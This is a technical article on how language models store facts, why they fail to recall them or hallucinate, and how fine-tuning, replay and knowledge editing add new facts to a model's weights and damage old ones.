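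The amount of repetition differed too. About 36,000 random strings fill a model with 6.9 million parameters, and at the settings Morris and colleagues report, the model would be trained on each string more than 50,000 times. Without both measurements on the same models, it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

The table does the calculation for a model with 7 billion parameters, using one invented person's record (47.6 bits) as the unit. The last row uses another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which the training data contained seven junk tokens for every useful one. Storage of the useful facts fell by a factor of about 20.

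| Training condition | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters | Records stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, many repetitions | 3.6 | 25.2 billion bits | 529 million |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits | 294 million |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits | 147 million |
| The same, with seven parts junk to one part useful | 0.05 | 0.35 billion bits | 7 million |

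These totals are extrapolated from much smaller models. They are also well below the earlier counting bound of 112 billion bits for a model of this size. Within that bound, 11.2 billion random three-digit codes would fit, compared with 1.4 billion at 2 bits per parameter.

Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model should have enough room for the better-known facts. Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate from word counts that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The drop from the second row to the last comes from how often the data repeat a fact and what surrounds it, not from the size of the model. Developers can change both the repetition and the surrounding text. When the researchers put a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address might identify a Wikipedia page, the drop shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor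 of 2.

A deployed model stores facts in the same parameters it needs for grammar, reasoning and everything else it does. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this competition in a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Some training examples get a yes-or-no label from a hidden rule, and the rest get random labels, which stand in for facts. One network must apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels. With enough spare parameters it can do both, but the amount of regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) that works best for the rule can make the network get some of the facts wrong. This trade-off was much weaker in image experiments with deeper networks that learned their own internal representations, so the exact results may overstate it for language models.

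### The long tail

In real training data, a few facts appear in millions of documents, while a huge number, called the long tail, appear in only one or two. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how far down this tail a model's knowledge reaches. The benchmark, first released in April 2026, has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when a university, museum or bridge opened. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

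Six models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question belongs to the first tier if the smallest model answers it, to the second if the next model is the first to answer it, and so on. The seventh tier contains questions that none of the six could answer. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rises on average by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of size explains 91% of the variance.

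Part of this regularity comes from the design. The five open models on the ladder are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and by construction each answers one more tier than the last. That alone gives a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters. It is more informative that dozens of models from other developers, trained on other data, lie near the same line.

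Models don't follow the fitted trend exactly, so a size estimated from a score has a 90% prediction interval that extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. An estimate of 1 trillion parameters therefore corresponds to a range of about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. The uncertainty is greater for closed models. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), Sturb and LawrenceC reran the first version of the analysis. They found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the original paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models, and the revised paper gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

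A second result, which held up in every version of the check, is that newer models recall facts little or no better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, newer models do far better than older ones of the same size, and one analysis, the Densing Law, estimates that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual recall accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to +0.33), compared with the 1.29 points that the Densing Law would predict.

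This fits the idea that arbitrary facts take up a certain number of bits however good the training is. A founding year from the last five centuries takes about 9 bits to store, and better reasoning training won't supply them. However, the data rule out only fast improvement, such as a doubling every few months. The upper end of the interval would still be equivalent to making models about 1.8 times larger each year.

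A model's total number of parameters matters more here than the number it uses for a given token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, but their total number of parameters predicted Li's scores better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li found something similar with their invented biographies. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model of the same total size that had 32 experts and used under 9% of its parameters at a time.

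A subject's fame is an imperfect guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it. For obscure places and institutions, models got the name right 30% of the time and the founding or opening year 26% of the time. For prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Li suggests that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, since every article about a famous bridge repeats its name but few mention the year it opened. This is an inference from proxies such as Wikipedia page views, because nobody counted the mentions in the training data. If it is right, a question about a familiar subject can still be far into the tail of the pretraining distribution.

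### Facts that are encoded but not recalled

A wrong answer on such a test does not prove that the parameters lack the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding (the weights store a fact) from recall (the model can produce it when asked). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses to every question.

To test encoding, they gave a model the text of the article up to just before the answer, about 100 words on average, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about the fact. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable responses to at least one of these prompts were correct. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked four questions, two like "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and two like "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"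 The fact counted as recalled if a majority of the model's responses to each of the four questions were correct.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Larger models mainly encoded more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while a growing share of the remaining errors were failures of recall.

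The definitions make some gap inevitable, because encoding requires success on at least one prompt, while recall requires success on every question. The same difference separates the parametric knowledge boundary from the outward one. But it can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 still missed 17% of the facts it had encoded when Calderon and colleagues looked only at questions in the original direction. A more serious problem is that a 100-word passage may help a model guess. The researchers tried to choose answers that the passage would not give away and did not allow written reasoning in this test, but some of the 95–98% may still be correct guesses.

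Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the encoded facts, it recalled 85% of the popular ones and 63% of the rare ones. Ordinary rewording made no significant difference. This is compatible with the results of Haller and colleagues, who tested much stranger changes, namely typos and inverted word order.

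The direction of the question mattered more. Models that have read "A is B" often cannot recall A when given B, a failure called the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple-choice with four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but can retrieve it in only one.

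Their multiple-choice result has another explanation, though. When Oasis is among the options, a model can check each band and pick the one whose first gig was at the Boardwalk, even if the association runs only in the original direction, from band to club. Under either explanation, the information is in the parameters, and whether the model recalls it depends on how the question is worded.

This problem can be extreme when the training text always presents a fact in the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li report that, in earlier experiments, models trained on a single fixed biography of each person could memorise it word for word and still answer almost no questions about the person. Models trained on many differently worded biographies could use the same facts to answer questions. The training text therefore affects recall as well as storage, and developers can improve recall by rewriting the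 text.

### Thinking as an aid to recall

Written reasoning helps with recall, even on questions that need no reasoning. In models trained to reason before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, though the strongest models still failed on 11–12% of all the facts. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between popular and rare facts shrank from 21 points to about 12, and for GPT-5, the gap between the two directions shrank from 9 points to 2.

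Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mostly helps the model to find what it has already stored, perhaps in the way that people remember a name by thinking about related things. Reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. It also led the models to give the correct answer more consistently, which is evidence against the idea that it helps by making the eight responses more varied, so that one is more likely to be right. The models probably work out some answers from other facts, but it's hard to see how they could deduce the venue of a band's first gig. Reasoning uses extra computation on every question, including the many that a model could have answered at once.

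### How both studies can be right

The best models have encoded nearly every fact in the Wikipedia-based benchmark but answer only 22–28% of the questions in the hardest tier of Li's, mostly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of facts. Developers are especially likely to include Wikipedia in pretraining, and other websites copy it, so even its least-read pages are probably well represented. Some of Li's hardest questions are about researchers whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. Encoding is therefore nearly saturated for encyclopaedic facts, but there are a great many more obscure facts that models do not know.

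The tests also differ in how they score a missed answer. Li asks each question once, with no helpful passage, so a fact counts as unknown if the model has encoded it but cannot recall it, or declines to state it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, against 73% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the older model refused 15%. Accuracy on this benchmark is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the parameters contain.

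Written reasoning added only 2.3 points on average in Li's comparison of 30 pairs of models. The benefit was greatest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh, as would be expected if reasoning retrieves stored facts but cannot create them. Refusals again make the results harder to interpret, since some models became more cautious when they reasoned, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points. The Wikipedia study also requires correct answers to four questions about each fact, so any increase in reliability raises its scores considerably.

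Three failures can therefore look identical to a user. If the fact was never in the data, the guessing bound applies. If it appeared a few times but the model did not retain it, the obstacle is capacity or training, and a larger model or more repetition may remove it. If the model encoded the fact but cannot recall it, more computation at the time of the answer or better post-training may be enough. Showing the model the passage that originally contained the fact, with the answer cut off, is a rough way to detect this last case, even in a closed model.

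### Why a gap produces a fluent wrong answer

A model that lacks a fact could simply say so. To see why a base model usually doesn't, recall the result of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which ties the rate of false statements to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. The link is a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose the training data contain n statements, and a particular fact makes up a share p of all such statements in the world's text. The probability that it appears exactly once in the data is n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all facts and dividing by n gives

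Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is the expected share of the data that consists of facts seen once. A fact is missing from the data altogether with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected share of *new* text that consists of unseen facts is

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

For rare facts, p is tiny and the two sums are almost equal, so we can estimate how much is missing by counting the facts that appear once.

A model that imitates new text well will state birthdays that were not in its training data about as often as that text does. The model has no way to tell which of the 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of these statements will be false, and all of them will look like the true statements in the training data.

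*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument from arbitrary facts to errors in general. It compares generating text with a simpler task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. In this task, half of the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do it by calling a statement valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that

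err ≥ 2 · err_valid − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_valid is its error rate on the simpler task. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. If a model can only guess at random which statements are valid, err_valid is one half. If possible errors also far outnumber valid statements and the model is well calibrated, almost everything it generates on the subject is false. The bound holds whatever the reason for the difficulty, so it also covers models that are too weak for a task such as counting letters.

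The bound based on facts seen once does not predict errors about facts that appear many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* points out that the titles of published articles should be among these facts, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The bound may fail to predict these errors partly because the theory allows an ideal learner to retain a fact after seeing it once, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only half as much after seeing each fact 100 times as after 1,000. The bound also does not predict the recall failures on Wikipedia facts.

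The theory also concerns calibrated models, and base models tend to be calibrated. Post-training can trade some calibration for fewer false statements. GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 600. The second guesses, is right one time in ten, and scores 640, so it ranks higher despite giving 360 false answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

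The paper's remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer that is correct with probability p then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p exceeds t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and a guess with a 10% chance of being correct loses 8 points on average.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not prove that benchmark scores drive how developers train their models. The best evidence that post-training matters is that models with similar gaps in knowledge respond to them differently. Li measured how often models gave a wrong answer rather than a refusal when they failed a question in the three hardest tiers. GPT-4.1 did so 98–99% of the time, and the small versions of GPT-5 did so 3–4% of the time. Models were especially likely to invent founding years, giving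 wrong answers to 37–47% of those questions, against less than 1% for capital cities. Any four-digit number in the right range is a plausible year. How well a model can judge when to decline is a separate problem from whether its training encourages it to try.

### Closed-book results in late 2026

The most useful current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book test in which models have to answer from memory. It contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and refusals carry no penalty, so a score of 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

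When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored barely above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs it. By the spring of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the company's leaderboard with a score of 33, and GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. In the autumn, the company reported a net score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra and an accuracy of 67% for Claude Fable 5.1. It now lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the leader on the latest version of the test, with an accuracy of 79%. The test has changed since the spring, so some of the rise from 57% to 79% may not be real progress.

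Such a rise does not contradict the finding that storing a fact takes as much capacity as before, because the newer models may be larger, be trained on more recent data or recall more of what they store. Their developers do not disclose their sizes.

A hallucination rate alone is a poor measure of what a model knows, and the model that knows the most does not have the lowest rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate on the latest leaderboard, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%, but it is too small to have stored many of the answers, so it must achieve its low rate mainly by declining to answer.

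Developers' own figures also depend heavily on how they measure. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compares archived copies of the post in which OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra. The first copy, from 2:23 p.m., gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. the rates were 2% and 9.4%, which raised the reported improvement over Sol from a factor of 2.9 to a factor of 4.7. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users.

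## Adding new facts to the weights

No parameter-based method can supply a fact that is missing from all its data, but developers who have the fact can train the model on it. Although pretraining stores a great many facts by ordinary gradient steps, a model later fine-tuned on new facts can often recite them without being able to use them, and it may lose some of what it learned earlier.

### One write, step by step

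In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) write invented facts one at a time into Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. One fact is that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

They first turn the fact into training examples, each with a prompt x and a desired answer y of T tokens. Training then lowers the loss

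L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gives every token of the desired answer a high probability. Each gradient step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

In the main experiments, the researchers freeze the model's weight matrices during these steps. They add a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, to each matrix W and train only B and A. This method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), whose theoretical expressive power Zeng and Lee studied. With a rank of 16, the correction to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix takes 32,000 numbers instead of a million. After training, the researchers replace W with W + BA, and the next write starts from these merged weights.

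They then test the model on questions not in the training examples. Depending on the question, the model must state the fact, apply it, combine it with other knowledge, or contrast it with what is normally true. One question is whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepts only the correct conclusion, that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that states the fact about zorvathine but draws no conclusion about the vessel.

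The difference between lenient and strict accuracy shows how often a model can state a fact without using it properly. When the training examples repeated one sentence in two fixed formats, lenient accuracy after a single write was 26–28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy. With 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact, the difference was only 3–4 points.

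Training for longer on the repeated sentence, up to 192 steps instead of 24, did not consistently help the model apply the fact. A set of 24 different restatements and recall questions, with no worked applications, cut the difference from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so the varied examples did not work just by revealing the conclusions. Allen-Zhu and Li's results on varied biographies in pretraining also suggest that variety helps.

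### New facts are slow to learn and can damage old ones

The best-known early study of such training is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which used real facts and Google's PaLM 2-S. To find out which facts the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting one most-likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. By Calderon and colleagues' distinction, some of these facts may have been encoded but very hard to recall.

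They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model fitted the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when test accuracy was usually highest, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made little difference to test accuracy at that point. With further training, the model fitted the unknown examples too, and test accuracy fell.

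A linear formula fits this decline well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u.

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has fitted, and u is the share made up of unknown examples it has fitted. If half the training examples are known and half unknown, a model would score about 40.6% after fitting all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and about 36.4% after fitting everything. The damage was much greater when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on the facts the original model had known best then fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

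Stopping early avoids most of this damage, but mainly because the model has not yet learned the new facts. It therefore works well when the new facts got into the training data by accident, but poorly when the aim is to teach them. The same is true of the method in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026), which rewrites fine-tuning answers so that they contain only claims the base model can already recall consistently. This reduced factual hallucinations in Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B while largely preserving their other abilities.

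The harm done by new facts also depends on which facts accompany them in training. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained small Qwen models on invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When all the examples for one attribute were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. Even a few unfamiliar examples did serious harm when there were no familiar ones of the same kind. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage. A developer teaching a model about new products would therefore do well to include some products it already knows.

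### Why old facts suffer

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented biographies and tracked what it learned. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then stayed flat for a long time while the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, learned to pick out the person's name. The model learned facts about individuals only after this plateau, and at the same time it began to make confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen.

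The model was therefore already confidently wrong about the new people when fine-tuning on them began. Within the first few hundred steps, its accuracy on the people it had learned about earlier collapsed, although it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Replay (mixing old material into the new training data) helped restore accuracy on the old facts but did not prevent the initial collapse.

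A toy memory helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose a single weight matrix W stores facts by turning a key vector k, which represents a subject and the attribute in question, into a value Wk, which represents the answer. To store a new value v for k, the smallest sufficient change is

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The same change shifts the output for any other key q by (v − Wk) · (kᵀq)/(kᵀk). If q is at right angles to k, the old fact stored under q is unchanged. If q and k have the same length and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, the old output moves by 30% of the correction. Real models have many layers and nonlinear steps, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) also identifies interference between overlapping representations as a main cause of such errors, and finds that forgetting grows with the overlap. It reduces the problem with self-distillation,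 which penalises the model for drifting from its earlier output probabilities.

Studies disagree about the role of attention. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, and reproduced the collapse in a toy network without attention. They concluded that the damage is mostly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately and seem to hold many of the stored associations. Dang and colleagues, however, found that attention to people's names weakened as hallucinations increased. They used pretrained models, which may behave differently from a small network trained only on biographies. The weaker attention could also be a symptom rather than a cause, because the training on familiar facts that restored it also changed the rest of the network.

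### Hidden or erased?

The old facts may still be in the weights after this collapse. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate lists of possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly returned as training continued, then slowly declined. Since group A never reappeared in the training data, the facts that returned must have stayed in the weights.

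The toy memory explains the collapse if all the keys share a component. Every new fact then pushes every old output in a similar direction, towards the answers on B's list. The old outputs move together, so the differences between them survive, but the answers on A's list no longer score highest. Transformers also rescale their internal vectors to a standard length, so a large common shift shrinks the part that is specific to each fact. Eventually this interferes with the new facts too, and training reverses it. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

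When the researchers subtracted the average change in the model's output scores for group A, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also tried a related repair on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, after fine-tuning it on new facts. From each weight update, they removed the single direction in which the update was largest. This restored most of the old facts, but the model lost some of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

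Without this repair, whether OLMo 2 recovered old facts depended on the new facts it was learning. It recovered them while training on invented people with random employers and home towns, but not while training on real products, perhaps because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. That would be a problem for practical updates, where new facts usually have such regularities, but the evidence comes from a single pretrained model.

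### Twenty facts in sequence

Keeping a model up to date takes many writes. O'Neill and colleagues wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. By the strict standard, the model answered 1% of the questions correctly when every write used repeated statements and 46% when every write used varied examples. These figures exclude questions that contrast a fact with what is normally true. With a second set of facts, the strict scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

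As a control, the researchers also gave the original model the fact in its prompt. It scored 91%, compared with 4% without the fact, but both scores used lenient grading and are not comparable with the strict scores that follow. On strictly graded questions that require applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the model answered about 46% correctly from its weights after twenty varied writes. The same model answered 77% correctly when the researchers put the relevant fact back into the prompt. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from difficulty accessing the stored fact, since the model could usually reason with the fact when it was in the prompt.

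Twenty varied writes also did some general damage, lowering accuracy on a mixed set of 100 arithmetic, knowledge and formatting questions from 81% to 62%.

Changing the training method worked less well than varying the examples. The researchers tried distillation, in which a model without the fact in its prompt (the student) learns from a copy that has it (the teacher). When the student learned from answers the teacher had written, strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 13%. When it learned from the teacher's probabilities on the student's own answers, accuracy was 27–31%, still well below the 46% from direct training on varied examples. Forcing successive LoRA corrections to use different directions made no clear difference, but the corrections already overlapped very little.

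A further experiment varied the method used to write a fact separately from the method used to write later facts. For each of 24 facts, the researchers wrote the fact into the weights, wrote ten more, and then tested the model on the first. The table gives the strict accuracy.

| | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
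| First fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points on average (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3). Switching the first fact to varied examples had no clear effect. Retention therefore depends mostly on what the model learns afterwards, so a developer cannot protect a fact just by teaching it well.

One possible reason is that 24 steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied examples, a difference O'Neill and colleagues did not control for. Another is that repeating one sentence pushes the whole model towards one answer, much like the common shift that Palit and colleagues describe. Among facts for which the model failed every question, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact written later.

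Writing a fact into the weights raises the probability the model assigns to a standard sentence stating that fact. For the forgotten facts on which the model failed every question, a median of 69% of that increase (in log-probability) remained after all twenty writes. This suggests that later writes blocked access to these facts without erasing them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because part of the increase may reflect familiarity with the style of the training sentences, which later writes in the same style would maintain. The researchers did not try to recover the answers.

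### Letting the model write its own training text

Writing two dozen good examples by hand for every new fact would be laborious, but a language model can write them. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, which also trains the model to write examples that it will learn well from. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of the passage's implications, called self-edits. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each list and ask the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. They then train the original model to produce more lists like the one whose copy scored best.

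SEAL was tested with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The table shows how accurately the model answered questions without seeing the passage, after training on either one passage or 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
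| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL, after two rounds of training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage barely helped, which agrees with the results on repeated statements. SEAL's gain of 14 points over the unmodified model is substantial, but the updated model still missed more than half of the questions about the passage used to update it. SEAL is also slow to train. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and each round used 50 passages with five self-edits each, which would take two to three hours to test one at a time. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model design its own template for the self-edits instead of following a human one.

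SEAL was not designed to protect earlier knowledge, and accuracy on earlier passages declined as the edits accumulated. To reduce this forgetting, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, train the model to choose which of its layers to update for each passage, rewarding it for learning the new passage and penalizing it for forgetting old ones. They wrote 100 SQuAD passages into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one after another. The final model correctly answered 1.3% of the questions about earlier passages with SEAL's procedure and 20.5% with the learned choice of layers.

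That is a large improvement over SEAL, but the unmodified model, which had not been trained on the passages, answered 28.2% of the questions correctly. The sequence of updates therefore left the model worse at these questions than when it started. Always updating the last ten layers retained almost as much (20.1%) as the learned choice of layers, but was worse for learning each new passage. Neither version rehearsed old material.

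### Replay, and the floor set by capacity

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, argue that learning something new does not have to cause forgetting. On their account, a model forgets when its outputs on old inputs drift, and training can penalise that drift directly. They minimise

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay,

where L_replay measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on old text have moved from those of a frozen copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The original pretraining data is often unavailable, so they let the frozen copy generate the old text itself.

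Replay eliminated forgetting in a small model that learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and modular addition in turn. It nearly eliminated forgetting in a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics, and replaying generated text worked as well as replaying real pretraining data. Replay also allowed high learning rates, which speed up training but increase forgetting when there is no replay.

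The exceptions were models with no spare capacity. The researchers pretrained 6-million-parameter models on English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could not, however strong the penalty, because it could reduce its errors in one language only by increasing them in the other. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on up to about 840 tokens per parameter. It is hard to say whether such a model has spare capacity, since most experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and none measured it directly.

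Zucchet and colleagues found that replay works less well for individual facts. One likely reason is that most such facts are arbitrary. A modest sample of generated text will draw on the model's grammar and general knowledge many times, but it may never mention the year a particular bridge opened. Replaying such a sample should prevent a shift that affects all old facts together, but it should do much less to keep single facts from being gradually forgotten.

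General behaviour is easier to protect. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, fine-tuned three small assistants on 9,600 questions and answers from technical documents or biomedical articles. The biomedical articles appeared between May and August 2026, after the release of all three models, so many of the facts were new to them. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on five general benchmarks by an average of 28.1 points. Most of the drop came from a change in style. The training answers were short, and the models' typical response to a set of instruction-following prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no written answer, barely changed.

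Their remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training, and then to penalise drift on those answers. This cut the average loss to 2.4 points, and the model learned the new material just as well. The loss was 20.6 points when the penalty was applied to the new domain answers instead, and 9.2 points when it was applied to text the model generated without any instruction. Marek and colleagues also used text generated without instructions and reported almost no forgetting in a 1-billion-parameter assistant, but they measured forgetting with knowledge and science tests like MMLU, which can miss damage to how a model responds.

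The models learned a modest amount in all these runs. With the remedy, their accuracy on questions about the taught facts rose by about 15 percentage points. Each model saw each training example just once. More repetition would probably teach them more, as it did for Allen-Zhu and Li's models, but it would risk more forgetting.

Average scores can also hide losses. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found that after one update on medical exam questions, average accuracy on four unrelated tasks rose by 0.05 points, even though 3.56% of the answers had changed from right to wrong, because 3.61% had changed from wrong to right. Replay generated from several tasks did protect tasks that were not among them. But when replay replaced 59 of 256 new examples, the gain on the medical questions fell from 1.17 to 0.49 points, so a developer with a fixed training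 budget has to give up some new learning to use it. The replay text also needs to change between passes. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model memorised its replay text when it saw the same set in every pass, and its perplexity on other text rose from 24.6 to 172.

### Editing one fact directly

Knowledge editing tries to avoid general retraining by changing only the weights that produce a particular answer. One family of methods makes a rank-one change to a feed-forward layer, using a more refined version of the formula for ΔW above. This is quick and suits a single correction, such as Messi's new club. But as the formula shows, the edit also shifts any other fact with an overlapping key.

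These shifts accumulate as a model is edited. According to research summarised in *KLOD* (2026), models edited many times can forget earlier edits and get worse at reasoning and question answering. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) traces the damage to a few dominant directions in the pretrained weight matrices, which general abilities depend on and repeated edits gradually disrupt. Its method protects those directions, and it substantially preserved general abilities in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Qwen3-4B was badly damaged after only twenty writes, but the two tests used different facts and questions, so they don't show which approach is better.

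An edit may also cover up the old fact without removing it. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding that masking less than 10% of the edited weights reverses more than 70% of edits made by two well-known methods.

### Which obstacles are matters of principle

A training set cannot include an event that has not happened yet or a private document whose owner never supplies it. Better fine-tuning will not change this, and a search engine has the same two limits. Neither limit applies once the fact exists and the developer has it.

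A model of a given size can also hold only a limited number of facts. Once it is full, new facts must displace old ones, whichever training method the developer uses.

Interference, by contrast, does not appear to be a limit in principle. A developer could pretrain the model from scratch on the new facts together with the old data, and there is no reason to think that twenty more facts would not fit. The 1% score after twenty writes therefore reflects the order and form of the training, and does not show that no suitable parameters exist. Old facts also partly recover during training and return when researchers remove one direction of the update, which is further evidence against such a limit. However, no model in these experiments absorbed a long sequence of new facts while keeping nearly all of them usable and losing nothing else.

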